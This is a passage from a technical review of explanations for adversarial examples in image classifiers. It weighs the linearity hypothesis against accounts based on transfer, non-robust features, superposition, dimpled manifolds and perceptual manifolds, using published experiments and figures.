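Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of capacity by repeatedly doubling the size of a small convolutional network on MNIST, starting with layers of 2 and 4 filters. The smallest networks could learn to classify ordinary digits accurately, but when trained with PGD, they gave every digit the same class. Larger networks learned to resist PGD, and their adversarial training loss fell as capacity grew. Kurakin and colleagues also found that larger adversarially trained networks were more robust on ImageNet, with some exceptions under many-step attacks.

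Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks resisted one-step attacks better even without adversarial training. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that larger networks have smaller gradients, which helps against attacks that follow the gradient directly, but are more vulnerable to Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack. This resembles the curved margin in the first table, where the gradient is small at the image even though the margin drops a lot elsewhere within the budget.

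### The distance over which a network is "too linear"

For a linear classifier, making the slope smaller does not help by itself. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that adversarial training of logistic regression with labels y = ±1 amounts to minimising

$$\log\!\Big(1 + \exp\big(\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - y\,(w^\top x + b)\big)\Big)$$

The attack subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from every margin. Halving w and b halves this reduction, but it also halves the margin, so the same images remain vulnerable. The classifier can become more robust only by changing the relative sizes of its weights and the constant b, which are the same for every image.

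A nonlinear network can have a large margin and a small slope at the same image, because its score can rise steeply between the classes and then level off. "Too linear" is a reasonable description, over the distance between classes, of a model that cannot level off. The phrase is misleading within the perturbation budget, because a vulnerable network may be too steep for its margin, too curved, or both.

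The two distances come closer together as the budget grows. In the three-point example, neighbouring points of different classes are 1 apart, so a budget of 0.3 leaves a gap of 0.4 in which the score can change. A budget of 0.45 leaves a gap of 0.1, and a budget of 0.5 leaves no gap. Something similar may have happened when Qin and colleagues raised the ImageNet budget from 4/255 to 16/255. LLR's accuracy under attack fell to 6.1%, no better than PGD training's, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 72.7% to 51.2%. Qin and colleagues suspect that this budget is too large, because their attack could erase objects from a photograph and add faint images of others.

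## Transfer between models and explanations based on learned features

According to claim 4, adversarial examples transfer because different models learn similar weights. A short calculation for two linear models shows how similar those weights have to be. An FGSM attack on a model with weights w moves pixel i by ε in the direction of wᵢ's sign. It shifts the score of a second model, with weights v, by

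$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{sign}(w_i)\, v_i$$

If both sets of weights are roughly normally distributed around zero and have a correlation of c, this shift is about c times the largest shift possible within the budget. Two unrelated sets of 784 weights typically have a correlation of about 1/28, so the attack would hardly affect the second model. But if the budget is three times what a direct attack on the second model would need, a correlation of one third is enough. Transfer between linear models therefore requires only moderately similar weights when the budget is large.

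### The 2014 test

Goodfellow and colleagues explain transfer by arguing that adversarial examples fill broad regions, which are likely to overlap between models. The regions are broad because a change fools a model if it lines up roughly with the gradient and is large enough. Overlap alone doesn't explain why models that misclassify the same altered image often give it the same wrong class, so they also propose that all networks trained for a task resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the data, because learning algorithms pick up patterns that generalise.

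To test this, they made adversarial digits for a deep maxout network and gave them to a shallow softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network. The table shows how often each shallow model chose the maxout network's wrong class.

| Second model | Out of all the maxout network's mistakes | When both models were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF | 16.0% | 54.3% |

The first column mostly reflects how often the second model made a mistake. Dividing the first column by the second shows that the softmax model misclassified about 65% of the digits that fooled the maxout network, and the RBF network misclassified about 29%.

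The gap between 84.6% and 54.3% is the best evidence here for a shared linear component, since the maxout network's mistakes resemble the linear model's more than the RBF network's. But the two percentages cover different sets of digits, and the 84.6% is hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated models would agree. Random guessing among the nine wrong classes would give 11%, but mistakes are not evenly spread. A damaged 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0, so two models might agree on it without having similar weights. Comparing the models' agreement on ordinary mistakes would have helped.

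Goodfellow and colleagues also found that when the RBF network and the softmax model were both wrong, they chose the same class 53.6% of the time. They conclude that even the RBF network behaves in a partly linear way. Resemblance between digits could also produce that figure. The RBF network agreed with the maxout network at almost the same rate.

In the test, the softmax model correctly classified about 35% of the digits that fooled the maxout network and assigned another 10% to a different wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis does not explain all of the maxout network's mistakes, or all of those that transfer.

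Transfer was stronger between networks of the same design. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested an ensemble that averaged twelve maxout networks, which differed only in the random choices made during training. Examples made for a single member fooled the ensemble 87.9% of the time, compared with 91.1% for examples made for the ensemble. The networks clearly had a lot in common, but this doesn't show that what they shared was linear.

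Similar weights are one possible explanation for transfer between models. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) also lists similar features and similar decision boundaries.

### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how much two models' adversarial examples could overlap. For each digit, they looked for as many perpendicular directions as possible in which a change with a 2-norm of 5 would fool the network.

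Under the linear approximation, if a direction must have a cosine of at least α with the gradient to succeed, at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can succeed. If the budget is three times the length of the shortest successful change, α is one third and up to nine such directions can succeed. If the budget is ten times that length, up to a hundred can.

For a fully connected network on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of about 44 perpendicular directions per digit that fooled the network, of which about 25 also fooled a deeper one. Random mixtures of the directions, scaled to the same length, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. The directions can't all lie close to the gradient, because 44 perpendicular directions equally close to it would each be about 81 degrees away. Their success supports the idea that adversarial examples fill broad regions,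 and Tramèr and colleagues count it as further evidence that networks behave too linearly.

The figure of 25 dimensions depends on the perturbation budget, because the maximum number of dimensions grows with the square of the budget. The budget here, a 2-norm of 5, is large for MNIST and exceeds the size of the change that gave the image in Goodfellow's lecture a different true class. The overlap also depends on the networks. With two convolutional networks, Tramèr and colleagues found about 15 adversarial directions for the first and only about 2 that transferred to the second.

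They then measured how far apart the models' boundaries were. In the adversarial direction, the first network's boundary was an average distance of 1.64 from the starting digit, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. An attack of length 5 goes far past both. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, still much too small to prevent transfer. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close together in random directions and in the direction of a real digit from another class.

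These measurements explain transfer even between networks with very different weights, because their boundaries can still be in nearly the same place.

### A perturbation that needs no model

The strongest evidence for a common linear component comes from a change that Tramèr and colleagues computed without attacking any model. They moved each 3 and each 7 a distance of 4 towards the other class, along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. This direction is also the weight vector of the nearest-centroid classifier, which Tanay and Griffin used as the reference for boundary tilting.

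| Model | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

All four models therefore respond to the same linear pattern, though the convolutional network does so less. Some of the altered digits contain a faint trace of the other digit, but their correct labels remain obvious. The method also worked on DREBIN, a set of malware and ordinary programs described by 1,000 yes-or-no features. Changing an average of fewer than 10 features cut accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a network.

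*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* also proves a sufficient condition for this kind of transfer. It treats each model as a fixed mapping from pixels to features followed by a linear classifier. The shift fools the model on some images if the mapping approximately turns the difference between the class averages in pixels into the difference in features, and if the classifier's weights line up with that feature difference. The convolutional network did not meet this condition, but the shift still fooled it on 24% of the digits.

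Transfer can also fail completely between two vulnerable models. Tramèr and colleagues began with a linear model and a quadratic model that classified images of 3s and 7s. Adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then changed two pixels at the centre of every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The product of the two pixels now identified the class perfectly.

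A linear model can't use the product of the centre pixels as a clue, because it adds pixels rather than multiplying them. It kept relying on the shape of the digit, and ordinary gradient attacks still fooled it. The quadratic model relied on the product, and changing the signs of the centre pixels fooled it. Both models were accurate and easy to fool, but neither attack worked on the other model because they had learned different features. Transfer therefore depends on whether models use the same features, and models with similar linear weights are one case where they do.

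### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made shared features the centre of their explanation. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With class labels y = ±1, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\, f(x)\,] \;\ge\; \rho \;>\; 0$$

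It is *robustly useful* if the correlation stays positive when an attacker picks the worst change within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \;\ge\; \gamma \;>\; 0$$

A *non-robust feature* helps predict the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. Standard training favors features only for how well they predict the label, so it does not discourage a network from using non-robust ones.

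The main experiment tests whether adversarial changes contain patterns that help to classify images. Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a different class as the target, and altered the image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to that class. They relabelled the image with the target class. A picture that still looks like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the new training set looks entirely mislabelled to a person. They trained a fresh network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

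| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising because the network got 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, compared with 10% for guessing, even though every altered dog it trained on was labeled "cat". If it had learned the visible shape of a dog, it would have called real dogs cats, so it must have learned something from the invisible changes that also applies to real cats.

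In a second experiment, they rebuilt the training images so that they mainly contained the features an adversarially trained network used. Standard training on these images produced a substantially robust network. When they used a standard network's features instead, the resulting network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Standard training can therefore produce either a robust or a fragile network, depending on the features in the data.

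This is a problem for the linear explanation only if that explanation is meant to be complete. An example with two made-up features shows how the two accounts are compatible. The first feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages +0.02 and −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses only the first is right 84% of the time, and the average image lies 1 unit from its boundary. The most accurate classifier uses both features and gives the second 200 times as much weight. It is right 98.7% of the time, but the average image lies only 0.025 units from its boundary.

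That second classifier is linear, so the dot-product argument explains why a tiny change fools it. But the linear explanation largely takes the direction of the classifier's weights for granted, whereas Ilyas and colleagues' account explains that direction by the usefulness of the second feature. They analyse the general version of this example, with two normally distributed classes, and prove that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the one implied by the data.

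The explanation based on learned features also differs from boundary tilting on why the boundary tilts. Tanay and Griffin blamed overfitting, but in this example tilting the boundary makes the classifier more accurate on new images. Transfer helps to distinguish the two explanations, because networks that overfit chance patterns in different training sets should have boundaries that tilt in different directions, and so should share few adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of MNIST and found that they shared many, as expected if the networks had learned the same real patterns.

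Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation of transfer directly. They trained five architectures on altered images made with a ResNet-50 network. The more an architecture learned from these images, the more often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it after ordinary training. Five architectures is a small sample, but the original form of claim 4 does not predict this pattern.

### Replies to the wrong-label experiment

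*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces a set of replies, three of which question what the experiment proves.

Goh (2019) points out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that an adversarial change may also contain faint traces of robust features. In the version with random target classes, he found that these traces could explain at least 23.5% accuracy out of the reported 88%, so most of the accuracy still needs another explanation. The version with fixed target classes is less open to this objection because its visible features point towards the wrong answer.

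Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it too learned to classify the original test set. He argues that the wrong-label experiment with adversarial images is a case of a more general effect, learning from errors. A network's mistakes contain information about how it classifies, so a second network trained on them may partly be copying the first. The second network's success is therefore weaker evidence about what the adversarial changes contain. Wallace's result doesn't rule out non-robust features, since the first network's behaviour may depend on them.

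Non-robust features can't be the only cause of adversarial vulnerability. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that reflect flaws in one classifier instead of patterns in the data. These examples don't transfer, and networks trained on them don't learn to classify the original images. The two failures occur together, which supports Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of transfer. Ilyas and colleagues accept Nakkiran's result and say that their own findings leave room for other causes.

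### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in how a network stores its features. A layer with n units has at most n mutually perpendicular directions. If it stores each feature as a direction, it can store more than n features only by letting the directions overlap, which is called *superposition*. This works well when few features are active at once, because the overlaps then cause little interference, which the network can remove by subtracting a small constant.

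An attacker can make the interference much larger. If feature i overlaps with a target feature by oᵢ, and the attacker changes the activity of feature i by δᵢ, the target feature changes by

$$\sum_{i} \delta_i\, o_i$$

Suppose the target overlaps with 100 other features by 0.1 each, some positively and some negatively. On an ordinary image, three of them are active with a strength of 1, so the interference is at most 0.3. An attacker who changes all 100 by 0.05, each in the direction that adds to the interference, causes interference of 0.5. Yet the attack has a 2-norm of 0.5, compared with 1.7 for the ordinary activity.

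This sum has the same form as wᵀη, the dot product that Goodfellow and colleagues used, with overlaps in place of weights and small changes to many features in place of small changes to many pixels. Superposition therefore involves the same mechanism, but in the network's internal representation rather than in the pixels. It also explains why unrelated patterns have any weight there.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 such networks on data in which features were active with different probabilities. The networks store more features when features are rarely active, so this probability controls the amount of superposition. They changed each input by up to 10% of the average input length and measured how much the reconstruction error grew.

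Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, apart from a dip where features were stored in opposite pairs. Changing the probability also changes the test data, which could itself affect vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis argue that any such effect should have weakened the trend they found.

Conversely, adversarial training made the toy networks store fewer features per hidden unit. In the pair examined, average interference was about twice as high in the non-robust network as in its robust counterpart. Many of the adversarially trained networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

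The evidence from a real image network is weaker. No one knows how to set the amount of superposition in a trained ResNet18, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They trained *sparse autoencoders* on ImageNet networks that had been adversarially trained with different budgets. A sparse autoencoder approximately reconstructs a layer's activity using a few features from a long learned list. The autoencoders worked better on the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition.

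They could think of no other reason for the improvement, but adversarial training might also make a layer's units vary together more, and activity that varies in fewer directions is easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap. They also found that PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the last group of layers, whereas FGSM examples activated 1.02 times as many. Interference would activate more features, though a comparison with random noise of the same size would be useful.

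Superposition can't explain every case, because FGSM easily fools logistic regression, which has no hidden layer in which to store features. If superposition does explain adversarial examples in deep networks, giving a network more hidden units to store the same features should reduce interference and make it more robust, even if the number of pixels stays the same. This prediction doesn't follow from the original argument. It is hard to test because a larger network may also learn more features.

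### Boundaries that cling to the images

Like Tanay and Griffin's work, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir and Melamed, 2021) starts from the thin part of pixel space that real images fill, which it treats as a low-dimensional surface, or manifold. In this model, the class boundary first moves quickly during training until it lies close to the surface, a phase the paper calls clinging. The boundary then slowly forms shallow bulges, or dimples, that put each training image on the correct side.

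The images are like points on a sheet of paper, and the boundary is like a second sheet lying almost on top of it. The boundary dips just below the cats and rises just above the dogs. A cat is far from a dog along the paper, but a tiny step straight down from the cat crosses the boundary. That step leaves the sheet of real images, so Shamir and Melamed expect it to look like random noise rather than like a dog.

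Like boundary tilting, the model places the boundary close to the data, but here the boundary bends around individual images. The model disagrees with the linear explanation about the boundary's overall shape, but the two are compatible over the short distance of an attack, where the network could be almost exactly linear and very steep in the direction perpendicular to the surface. In that case, the model would also explain the gradient's direction.

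Transfer is harder for this account to explain. An image space with thousands of dimensions has thousands of directions perpendicular to the surface, and nothing described so far would make two networks vulnerable along the same one. In the theorem by Melamed and co-authors about data in a flat subspace, the perpendicular weights keep their random starting values, so networks with different starting values would have unrelated perpendicular gradients and share few adversarial examples. Real images are not confined to a flat subspace, so the data may partly determine these gradients. The wrong-label experiment suggests that they do, since the adversarial changes contained patterns that helped a new network classify real images.

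### The set of inputs assigned to one class

In the most recent of these accounts, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) include inputs far from real images. They define a class's *perceptual manifold* as the set of all inputs to which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They sample this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the class's probability is high enough.

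They measure the spread of the samples with a participation ratio, the formula that Mehouachi and Jabari applied to the entries of a gradient. They apply it to the samples' variance along each principal direction to estimate how many directions the samples vary in substantially. The estimate is about 10 for photographs of one CIFAR-10 class and about 3,060 out of 3,072 for the samples from a standard network. For CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the images are larger and the estimate is above 135,000 out of 150,528, both for ordinary descriptions and for a string of meaningless letters.

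Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills most of the space, so every image is close to every class. In a simplified version with randomly placed ellipsoids, the squared distance from a random point to the set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the number of dimensions rose from very low to the maximum. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas a max-norm attack of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has a 2-norm of at most about 1.7. The simplified version therefore shows the direction of the effect, but its distances are larger than those of real attacks.

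The measurements on trained networks are more convincing. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, and it took a larger change to move a noise image into them. The sets of the most robust networks still had a dimension of about 250. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, such as deer at 80, the samples began to look like the animal. The relation is loose in places, however. One network reached 43% robust accuracy even though its sets had dimensions between 1,397 and 3,016, and the dimension for some classes had hardly fallen.

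The two measurements are also not independent. When a noise image needs only a tiny change to be confidently classified as a cat, the resulting sample is still nearly the same noise image, and a collection of noise images varies in almost every direction. A high participation ratio may therefore be a result of the short distance as well as a cause of it.

A high value does not always mean vulnerability either. Suppose a linear classifier separates completely black images from completely white ones by their average brightness, and is confident in "white" when the average is above 0.6. Adding 0.1 to every pixel of random noise is enough to make it confident, so the resulting samples are still noise and vary in nearly all dimensions, although the real images within each class are identical. Yet no change smaller than 0.5 per pixel can fool the classifier on a black or white image. This task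 is trivial compared with classifying photographs, but it shows that robustness does not strictly require a low-dimensional set.

Salvatore and colleagues present their account as an alternative to the linear one, which they say does not easily explain why PGD works better than FGSM. But for fragile networks, the two accounts lead to similar predictions. A linear model confidently assigns every input far enough in one direction to the same class, so the inputs in that class vary in almost every dimension. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used this reasoning to explain why ordinary networks make confident predictions about noise.

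The accounts differ more on robust networks. If the inputs a network assigns to one class vary in only a few hundred directions, the network can't be close to linear across the whole image space, though it may still be nearly linear around each photograph. But a high-dimensional set does not explain why one gradient step finds the nearby error, and neither do the isoperimetric theorems. Salvatore and colleagues also left out networks with masked gradients, whose sets are much harder to sample, so their samples provide no evidence about gradient masking.

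### Controlled tests of the causes

Most of this evidence comes from comparing networks that differ in several ways at once. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), Li, Fan and colleagues instead changed one suspected cause at a time. They attacked every network with FGSM because a stronger attack might hide the differences. Gradient masking could therefore have affected some of their results.

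Li and colleagues tested linearity using fully connected MNIST networks with different penalties on large weights. Under attack, the networks' confidence differed clearly by penalty, but their accuracy curves kept crossing. Li and colleagues conclude that linearity is related to confident mistakes, and that this test cannot show it causes the loss of accuracy. But smaller weights make a network less steep, not less linear, and rescaling a linear classifier changes its confidence without changing which images are vulnerable. One would expect this result if the penalty mainly rescaled the scores, so it is weak evidence either way about claim 2.

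In a second test, Li and colleagues replaced the softmax function with a separate probability for each class. Softmax makes the class probabilities add up to 1, so lowering one must raise another. With the replacement, confidence under attack fell, but accuracy improved only for budgets below about 0.1 and was worse above that. In a third test, they replaced the final layer with one that responds to the distance from stored patterns, much like an RBF network. Accuracy under FGSM rose considerably. Because the attack relied on the gradient of a distance-based output, showing that the network had become more robust would require a stronger or adapted attack.

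They also removed the CIFAR-10 training images that all ten shallow networks had consistently misclassified. A deeper network trained on the rest was more accurate under attack and slightly less accurate on unaltered images. As a control, they removed the same number of images at random. The result fits the idea that bending a boundary to fit difficult images brings it closer to other images, as in Tanay and Griffin's experiment with mislabelled noise. The removed images may also be ones that a network can classify only with non-robust features, so the test does not distinguish between the two explanations.

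In the clearest comparison, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on three sets of 11 classes, keeping the image size and number of training images the same and changing only what the classes were. In the first set, the classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same pictures, so images of different classes could be very similar. The second used ordinary ImageNet categories. In the third, every image was random noise, and the classes were bands of brightness, such as pixel values from 0 to 23.

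The brightness classifier was the most robust and the style classifier the least. The three classifiers rank in the same order by the ratio of the typical distance between classes to the typical distance within a class. Making the brightness bands overlap reduced robustness. All three networks had near-linear components and took many pixels as input, so these properties can't explain the difference in robustness. Explanations based on the data can account for it, because brightness gives a classifier thousands of pixels that all change substantially between classes, while an editing style may leave it only small differences to use.
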